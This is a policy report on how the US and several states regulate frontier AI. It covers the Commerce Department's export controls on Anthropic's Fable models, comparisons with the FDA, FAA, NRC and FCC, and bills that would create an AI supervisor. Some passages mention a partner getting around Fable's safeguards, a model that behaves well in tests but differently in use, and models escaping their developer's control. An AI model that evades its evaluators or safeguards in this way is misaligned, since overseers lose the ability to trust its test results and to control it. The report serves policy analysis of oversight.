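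Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, can use such a letter to tell one company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no proposed rule or public comment. The bureau had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and had sent them to Nvidia as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the government had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

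The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts this and adds that the partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

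Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic also pointed out that the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Outsiders had little evidence to judge whether the company or the government was right. Both had a stake in the answer, and they were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

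The legal basis became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Lutnick had relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for a worldwide restriction, which also cuts off civilians in countries such as Canada.

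A more basic difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but does not receive the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was insufficient.

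Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's most likely reply, which is that access to a model might in time give away the technology. A rival can use distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training its own on the answers. The essay responds that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat release of that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

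Writing the day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least "facially plausible". He suggested that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop a cyberweapon. Commerce would then have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution in case the model's safeguards failed. Lutnick's published letter did not make that case. It restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. On the published text, Commerce seems to have had the weaker legal position.

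No court ruled on the controls. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

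The letter also affected other developers. Ten days before Lutnick sent it, the President had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review process for frontier models. After the letter, HSF Kramer asked how voluntary such a review could be. On 26 June another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed" and said it involved even less process than the voluntary version.

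Commerce has not written the approach into its general rules on remote access. In November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which restricts the supply of remote computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries by requiring licences for the chips. The rule also formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list but which Commerce never enforced.

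### A dangerous model before its release

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model on lawfully obtained data. Its staff find that the model can guide a non-expert through making a dangerous pathogen. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and the company plans to release it next month. The table shows what each agency could do before the planned release.

| Agency or power | Require tests? | See the results? | Stop the release? |
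|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | No | Yes, if it knows to ask | Perhaps, through a court and on a doubtful theory |
| CFPB, EEOC, Civil Rights Division | No | No | No |
| FDA | Only if the developer offers the model for medical use | Same condition | Same condition |
| NHTSA | No | Only for a model used in vehicles | No |
| Commerce, reporting duty (until January 2025) | No | Yes | No |
| Commerce, export controls | Not directly | Not directly | In effect, by restricting foreign access |

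No one has used the model to deny anyone a loan, a job or an apartment, so the three agencies that handle discrimination and consumer finance have nothing to investigate. The FDA and NHTSA have no medical product or vehicle to examine.

In theory, the FTC could act before a model causes harm. It can ask a federal court for an injunction when it has reason to believe a company is about to break the law, and the unfairness test covers injury that is only likely. The test also requires that people could not reasonably have avoided the injury, which would be true of those who catch an engineered disease. However, the injury would come from a criminal who misused the model, and after Rytr the FTC is much less likely to hold a toolmaker responsible for that. A future commission could argue that the developer's own test results make the danger more than speculation, but it would still have to persuade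 a judge that a consumer protection law covers biological weapons, when courts have become less willing to let agencies stretch old statutes.

Deception would be easier to prove if the developer had publicly promised not to release such a model. But a developer that had made no promises would not have deceived anyone, so relying on this theory gives developers a reason to promise less. The FTC would also have to learn of the problem in time, and no law it enforces requires the developer to report it. CAISI might learn of it first if the developer had agreed to let it test the model, but such testing is voluntary and CAISI cannot block a release.

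If the reporting duty had still been in force, Commerce would have received the alarming results, but it would have needed another power to act on them. Of the powers discussed here, only export controls have taken a frontier model off the market. They might suit this case better than they suited Fable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the 2018 Act lets Commerce require a licence for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials would therefore not need to rely on the rule about military intelligence, but they would still have to show that access to the model is an export.

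Even then, the control would target the wrong people. The June letter stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not tell who was foreign. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could release the pathogen model to every US citizen and permanent resident, including anyone who wanted to start an epidemic. The controls would also shut out the developer's foreign researchers, some of whom might be best able to fix the model, a problem Rozenshtein raised about Fable. And because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, Commerce might be unable to control the model if the developer published the weights before a letter arrived.

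If someone used the model to make a weapon, federal prosecutors could charge that person, and the FTC could investigate what the developer had told the public. The case so far also assumes that the developer's staff looked for the danger and recorded what they found. If they had never run the biological tests, the FTC would have no results to demand, and none of these agencies could have ordered the company to run them before it released a general-purpose model.

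## Four models for an AI regulator: the FDA, FAA, NRC and FCC

Drug companies face much stricter rules than developers of general-purpose AI models. They can't sell a new drug until they have run trials and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves airliners before they carry passengers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors before companies build them, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters and other users of the radio spectrum. People who want an AI supervisor have borrowed from all four agencies, most often from the FDA.

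Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. Because the regulator can refuse approval, the firm has a reason to test in the way the regulator wants. Regulators also tend to set stricter standards than firms would choose, so firms test more. A firm that will need approval for its next product has a further reason to behave well with its current one.

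By that definition, the federal government did not have approval regulation for frontier models in 2026. In his June order, the President asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such gates amount to approval only if the government can block a release, and in June OpenAI had proposed denying CAISI that power.

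### The FDA: trials before sale

Congress built up the FDA's powers over half a century, usually after a disaster. A 1906 law let the government act against dangerous medicines only once they were on the market. In 1938, after a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

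A company now needs the FDA's consent both to test a drug on people and to sell it. After laboratory and animal studies, the company applies to begin human trials and may start them if the FDA does not object within 30 days. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials test it on up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials, which can involve thousands, typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment and can reveal less common side effects. The three phases together usually take years.

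The company then submits its trial results, manufacturing details and a proposed label. It must show that the drug is safe for its labeled use and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it is effective. Since almost every drug harms someone, the FDA weighs the benefits against the harms for a particular group of patients. For a new substance, the agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six for a priority drug.

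Company fees fund most of the FDA's review of new drugs. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits the fees with keeping the reviews adequately staffed, but warns that they give the industry leverage because the agency must regularly account to the companies for its budget. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends mandatory industry fees for an AI regulator to protect its independence. Fees can protect independence if the companies have no say over the terms, but the FDA negotiates its fee programme with the industry every five years before Congress renews it.

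After approval, the FDA inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, and can require new warnings or further studies, but it has less leverage than before. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but must first offer the company a hearing. In 2011, it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, based on a proxy for the babies' health. A larger trial found in 2019 that the drug did not work. The manufacturer contested the FDA's plan to withdraw approval, and Makena remained approved until April 2023.

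Proposals for an FDA-style regulator of AI predate ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016) argued that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms, and that the crises in the FDA's history resemble those that dangerous algorithms could cause. Gary Marcus asked senators for FDA-like reviews in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026). On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed an *AI Threat Prevention Act* that would require independent safety testing before a system is used or deployed, and would ban the most dangerous systems.

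All of them want the developer to bear the burden of proof. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies needed evidence to get them onto the market. An AI regulator might likewise make developers investigate questions they have no commercial reason to answer.

### The FAA: when the manufacturer checks itself

An airliner needs several permissions. A type certificate approves the design, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can build copies that match it. Each aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer must use calculations, laboratory tests and flight tests to show that the design meets a long list of safety rules. For example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must be so unlikely that engineers commonly aim for no more than one in a billion flight hours.

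Certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years. The manufacturer pays for its own tests, but taxes on air travel and general government revenue cover most of the FAA's costs.

The FAA issues experimental certificates for test flights because prototypes have to fly before it can approve their design. These certificates forbid the operator to carry paying passengers and normally keep the aircraft away from crowded areas. Anderljung and colleagues cite them as a precedent for licensing the development of frontier models. They are a better precedent than drug trials in one respect, because test flights put people on the ground at risk who, unlike trial volunteers, have not agreed to it. A stolen or badly controlled AI model might also harm people who have not agreed to the risk.

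The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every design, so Congress lets it delegate work to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, a unit of company staff approves many tests and documents on the FAA's behalf.

Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty reading set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157.

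Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds, but some of the FAA staff who needed to know did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA had delegated much of that assessment to Boeing.

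Boeing also had a reason to make the MCAS software seem minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

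In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say in who joins the delegated units, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with the units' work. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The FAA responded by capping the number of MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. A similar cap may interest an AI supervisor because it is a penalty between a fine and a complete ban. The FAA can also order repairs to a whole fleet and suspend or revoke a certificate, immediately in an emergency.

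The system that approved the MAX has also produced very safe flying. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. But a short-staffed AI supervisor would be tempted to rely on developers as the FAA relied on Boeing. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to examine the critical evidence themselves, with help from outside evaluators, whose work it considers consistently better than companies' self-assessments. A supervisor should probably also ask about late changes, since the version of the MAX that Boeing first described to the FAA was much less dangerous than the one it sold.

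### The NRC: permission to build

A power company needs the NRC's permission before it builds a reactor. Under the older procedure, it gets a construction permit first and an operating licence later. A newer combined licence covers both, but the NRC still checks that the finished plant matches the licence before the company loads fuel. The company must convince the NRC that the reactor will provide adequate protection for public health and safety. Its main evidence is a safety analysis of how the plant would behave in normal use and in accidents. It also submits an environmental report and plans for emergencies and security. An independent committee of experts reviews the safety case, and the NRC holds a hearing.

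NRC review is slow and expensive. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were reviewed for almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, before receiving their combined licences. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing a 12,000-page application for design approval, and waited about six years for the final certification. By law the NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges applicants for its staff's time, at a standard rate of more than $300 an hour in 2025, so applicants rather than the agency pay for the extra hours when a review is slow.

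The NRC supervises nuclear plants closely after approving them. It normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They can go anywhere in the plant and watch the staff at work, and the NRC rotates them periodically so that they do not become too close to the company. Licences last 40 years and can be renewed for 20 years at a time. The NRC can change, suspend or revoke them, and can order a plant to shut down. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

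Critics accuse the NRC of stopping the United States from building reactors. The commission opened in 1975, and until Vogtle's third reactor entered service in 2023, no commercial reactor had gone from first application to operation entirely under its authority. The critics argue that the NRC's incentives bias it toward caution, because people would blame it for an accident but few notice when a company decides not to build a safe reactor.

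Licensing added years and costs to reactor projects, but it wasn't the only obstacle. Companies with permission to build usually decided that reactors weren't worth the money. Orders collapsed in the 1970s, as electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected and borrowing became expensive. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC granted combined licences for 14 large reactors, but power companies completed only two, both at Vogtle. These were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, largely because of construction problems. NuScale's first planned project collapsed in 2023, after its reactor design had been certified, because the expected price of its electricity had risen.

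In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The act cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors by more than half and set a 25-month deadline for some applications to build an already approved design next to an existing plant. A May 2025 presidential order went further, calling for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. It is too early to tell whether the faster reviews will be as careful. The lesson for an AI supervisor is that if its enabling statute mentions only safety, officials will have little reason to consider the downsides of delay.

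Nuclear regulation appeals to people who think that building a frontier model may be dangerous in itself. The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance* recounts that Altman and Marcus both called for an international AI body at the 2023 Senate hearing. People sometimes compare such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons and leaves reactor licensing to national regulators such as the NRC.

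*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) draws more directly on domestic practice. It proposes a common scale of AI hazards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level, similar to how the Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities. Dedicated examiners would work inside the developers, as they do at nuclear plants and the largest banks. Resident inspection may be the easiest part of the NRC's work to copy, because there are few frontier developers and inspectors could notice that a company had skipped a safety test even if the test was imperfect.

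### The FCC: licences in the public interest

The FCC has five commissioners, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. A divided commission can act by majority vote, and its decisions may change when the majority does. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, commissioners may have little protection from dismissal.

Broadcasters, mobile networks and satellite operators need FCC licences because transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. An applicant gives the FCC details of its ownership, qualifications and equipment, and rivals and members of the public can object. The FCC must decide whether a licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". When several companies want the same commercial frequencies, it usually holds an auction. Licensing times vary widely, and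 a broadcasting licence lasts up to eight years. Industry fees cover the FCC's running costs.

The public-interest standard lets the commission deal with problems that Congress did not foresee, which would be useful for AI. It also gives officials a lot of room to act on their political preferences. In September 2025 FCC chairman Brendan Carr suggested that television stations could face action over a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC took Kimmel off the air within hours, though the commission had not opened a case or issued an order. An AI supervisor that could refuse licences on public-interest grounds could put similar pressure on a developer over its chatbot's political answers.

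The FCC seldom takes a licence away. It can revoke one after a hearing or refuse to renew it, but the company can appeal in court. RKO General lost its Boston television station in 1982, after more than a decade of proceedings, partly because it had not been candid with the commission. Fines are more common, though AT&T and Verizon have challenged the FCC's power to impose them.

The FCC has a separate system for equipment. Before a company can sell a phone or a wireless router, it must show that the device stays within limits on radio emissions. For most devices that transmit, an FCC-recognised laboratory runs the tests and a private certification body reviews the results, often within weeks. The certifier later checks samples of products on the market. The process is quick and cheap because the limits are known and laboratories can measure radio emissions precisely. AI has no comparable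 limit, so someone would have to write one before private certifiers could apply it.

In the 2023 debate, the FCC served as a model for how to structure a regulator, but none of the main participants proposed licensing AI models exactly as it licenses radio stations. Senator Bennet's Digital Platform Commission would have had five members, and its supporters wanted an expert body that could update its rules without waiting for Congress. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, is among the critics of AI licensing whom Carpenter and Ezell cite. Spectrum is scarce, so the government has to choose who may use it. There is no equivalent reason to ration permission to train models, so the case for an AI licence has to rest on safety.

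### What the public thinks of an "FDA for AI"

Anderljung and colleagues cited two polls on approval by a regulator "akin to the FDA", with 52% support in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023. The first figure appears to be a mistake. Their source, the Monmouth University Poll (2023), took place in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% against. In that poll, 52% is the share of people who had heard "a little" about recent developments in AI.

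Monmouth interviewed 805 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, so majority support is not quite certain. Support was 76% among adults under 35 and just under half among older adults. It was 70% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults a very similar question online that April and adjusted the answers to match the US population. It estimated that 70% were in favour and 21% against. Opinion may have changed in the three months between the polls, when GPT-4 was released, but the two organisations also recruited their respondents differently. Rethink Priorities warned that people might give "pseudo-opinions" when asked about such an unfamiliar subject. It also found that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives.

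Both polls asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI similarly to how the FDA approves drugs and medical devices. Someone could say yes because they wanted some kind of regulator, without having thought about a veto or the delay it might cause, so the polls didn't quite measure support for approval before release.

Later surveys found large majorities for compulsory safety measures, but they did not repeat the FDA question. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the AI Policy Institute after the Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024, reports that 80% of voters chose mandatory security standards and safety measures for the most advanced models over three other approaches. The institute campaigns for such rules. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if those rules slowed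 development. People seem to accept some delay, but these polls don't measure how much.

### How well approval would fit frontier models

The FDA approves a drug for a specific use in specific patients. General-purpose models aren't limited to specific uses or users, and their developers can't run a trial of every use.

AI Now concludes that FDA-style review works best on applications, such as a tool for reading X-rays. For the underlying models, it thinks identifying all the possible harms in advance may be intractable, and it suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, instead wants an approval gate for the model itself, because risks can start to spread there, and another for high-risk applications. It acknowledges that the FDA's methods may miss unexpected capabilities.

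The disagreement depends partly on which danger is being considered. Only a test of the X-ray tool can establish whether it finds tumours. But if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, reviewing the hospital software built on it won't reduce that danger. A frontier supervisor could limit its review to a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, much as the FAA asks whether an aircraft is safe and lets airlines decide whether it is worth buying. A developer would then not have to prove that its model was useful. AI Now would object, since it thinks regulators can't weigh risks properly without evidence of the benefits.

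Models also change after approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training can alter what a model does, as can the software built around it, which makes it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new product. They describe a situation in which a regulator knows everything about the original model but never sees the modified version. The FAA was in a similar position with MCAS, and it had approved the whole aircraft as an amendment to a type certificate first issued in 1967. An AI supervisor would need a rule on which changes require new tests, and developers would have an incentive to keep their changes just below that threshold.

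Unlike a drug that fails its trials and stays on the shelf, a model that fails its tests can still do harm if it is stolen or used internally. Requiring approval before sale would do little about either risk, so the FAA's experimental certificates and the NRC's construction permits are better precedents for the most dangerous models. After release, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it in hours, as Anthropic did with Fable, which is far quicker than removing a drug from pharmacies, but nobody can recall the weights if the developer has published them.

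The weakest point of the FDA model for AI is the tests. Researchers have measured liver damage from drugs for decades and know roughly what to look for and how many patients they need. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell found no established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. They compared red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well in tests but differently in use. Without reliable tests, a regulator with a veto might approve a dangerous model with undeserved confidence or block a safe one.

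Supporters of approval regulation can answer that drug testing was also crude when Congress first required it, and that it improved partly because companies needed the FDA's consent. Carpenter and Ezell accept that regulators learn in this way, but note that the FDA's system took most of a century to develop. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for seriously considering approval regulation, would prepare for it in stages before applying it to frontier models. This seems sensible for ordinary risks but less reassuring for catastrophic ones because, as Carpenter and Ezell admit, a severe accident could happen before regulators had finished learning.

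The length of the review is another difficulty. A model might no longer be at the frontier after a ten-month review on the FDA's schedule, while the 30 days in the President's order leave little time to investigate an alarming result. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns that expensive compliance could favour large companies, and suggests lighter requirements for small firms with few users.

Enforcement looks more promising. Doctors and insurers help the FDA by avoiding unapproved drugs, and AI has no equivalent profession. But frontier training needs huge data centres, which are visible to the companies that supply computing power. Carpenter and Ezell think this could help officials detect unreported training, at least within the country. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, but with medicines, European regulators gradually adopted stricter standards like those of the United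 States.

By July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues thought the industry and the administration might settle on a regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, rather than on any of these four agencies. Such a body would still need to decide who tests a model, who checks the tests and what happens when a model fails. The table shows how the four agencies handle these decisions.

| | FDA (new drugs) | FAA (airliners) | NRC (power reactors) | FCC (radio) |
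|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs permission | Trials on people, then sale | Test flights, design, production, each aircraft | Construction and operation | Use of most frequencies; sale of radio equipment |
| Applicant must show | The drug is safe and effective for a stated use | The design meets airworthiness rules | Adequate protection of the public | The licence serves the public interest; equipment meets emission limits |
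| Main evidence | Clinical trials | Calculations, laboratory tests, flight tests | Safety analysis, environmental report | Ownership and technical details; laboratory tests of equipment |
| Time | Years of trials, then 6–10 months of review | Usually 5–9 years for a new type | Almost 4 years for Vogtle | Varies for licences; often weeks for equipment |
| Who pays for the review | Mostly companies | Mostly taxpayers and air passengers | Companies, partly by the hour | Companies |
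| After approval | Side-effect reports, factory inspections, further studies | Repair orders, production checks | Resident inspectors | Licence renewals, sample checks of equipment |
| How permission is lost | Withdrawal after the offer of a hearing | Grounding, suspension or revocation | Shutdown order, suspension or revocation | Revocation or refusal to renew, both rare |
| Most useful idea for AI | The developer bears the burden of proof | Permission to test a dangerous prototype | Inspectors inside the company | Private certifiers working to a fixed limit |
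| Main problem for AI | Models have no single use | Reliance on the manufacturer's own staff | Little reason to count the cost of delay | A standard vague enough for political pressure |

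## Where laws and bills have placed the supervisor since 2023

Two of the agencies that people want an AI supervisor to copy, the NRC and the FCC, are commissions outside any government department. Most frontier AI laws and bills since 2023 instead put a new office inside an existing department, and a few give the work to an existing office. The choice of department matters because its head often decides who runs the office and how strict it is with developers.

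### California drops a regulator and New York adds one

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have had to certify to the division every year that they were obeying the law. The division could have issued guidance and charged developers fees to cover its costs.

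Amendments first moved the division to California's Government Operations Agency, and in August 2024 Wiener removed it, as Anthropic had asked. The bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve the agency's rules on audits and on which models the law covered. The attorney general would have enforced the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings.

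A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which created no regulator. Developers report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters like wildfires and earthquakes. The largest developers also send it summaries of the risks they have found in their internal use of models. The governor appoints the office's director, subject to state senate confirmation. The office can't set safety standards, and its main rulemaking power is to decide when a report to a federal agency can replace one to the state. Only the elected attorney general can sue for civil penalties. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions each year.

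Three parts of California's government share the work, but none of them has to judge whether a developer's safety plan is any good. That made the law cheap to run and probably easier to pass.

New York's RAISE Act also created no new office when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments, which became law in March 2026 and added an office inside the Department of Financial Services. The governor appoints the department's head, the superintendent, with the state senate's consent. The office can write rules and charge large developers for its costs, and it must report publicly each year. The attorney general brings cases seeking penalties.

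The department is a financial regulator that already examines banks and insurers and has written cybersecurity rules for them, so its staff know how to examine companies that don't welcome scrutiny. They have much less experience of testing AI models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the office can hire people with that experience.

Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in the weeks before Congress's June proposal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rep. Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws as a "closely related" statute.

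### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in early 2024 inside the department that handles digital policy. The Commission appoints one of its own officials to head the office. The office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, while national authorities oversee most uses of AI.

The powers legally belong to the Commission. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability and impose fines, which the EU's Court of Justice can review. It can also adjust the computation threshold above which the strictest duties apply. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, which gave the office a year to hire staff and talk to companies.

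The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, on getting businesses to use AI and on other parts of the Act. The total therefore overstates its size as a supervisor relative to the American proposals. The Commission wants a strong European AI industry, and the officials who supervise American developers report to the same leadership as those who promote European ones.

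### Congress settles on the Commerce Department

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks that suggested four possible supervisors: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a new coordinating body made up of several agencies. By December they had chosen Commerce and, with Senator Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there.

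This was the most complete design for an office that Congress had yet seen. The President would have appointed an under secretary with national security experience to lead it, subject to Senate confirmation. The under secretary would have had a year to write regulations and design a test that developers had to run before deployment. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review a model and could have prohibited its deployment. A developer could have appealed to the Commerce Secretary.

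The senators' bill would have let the office hire and pay up to 50 employees outside the normal civil-service rules. Eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would each have lent it at least one person for a year or more. The bill would have authorised $50 million. It limited the tests to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a model that might escape its developer's control for some other reason would have been outside the office's main task. The bill expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

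Some senators preferred the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have long worked on nuclear weapons. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had called for an independent licensing body two years earlier, proposed a compulsory testing programme in that department. The main House bills chose the Department of Commerce.

In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft proposed giving the supervisor's work to CAISI, a Commerce Department body that already tests models but has no statute of its own. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director. CAISI would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers' safety practices, and would review their findings. It would refer suspected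 violations to the US Attorney General, who could sue, as could state attorneys general who opted in.

The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, which would allow Congress to spend up to that amount but not oblige it to spend anything. CAISI would also receive fees from large developers and IVOs. It could pay technical experts as much as the Vice President earns, which is high for a civil servant but modest for a good AI researcher.

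CAISI would have needed the money, because the draft gave it 27 duties. Besides licensing IVOs, it would have developed ways to detect synthetic images, listed high-priority occupations for training and helped to find weaknesses in the chip supply chain. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft incorporated the text of an older bipartisan bill to put CAISI into law, which may account for the length of the list. Marcus and Welch had wanted a regulator with broad responsibilities in 2023, but CAISI's would have been mostly for research and advice, with a supervisor's job added near the end.

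The draft also contained an apparent mistake. To encourage companies to share information with CAISI, it barred any government from using that information to regulate the activity the information concerned. This makes sense for voluntary testing, but the ban covered everything CAISI received in the course of its duties from organisations able to develop or evaluate advanced AI. It might therefore have covered the IVO reports that CAISI was supposed to pass to the Attorney General.

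Three weeks later the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate Obernolte bill that would put CAISI into law without making it a supervisor. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill authorised $20 million a year. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Congress had given CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

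### The FRONTIER Act's one-line office

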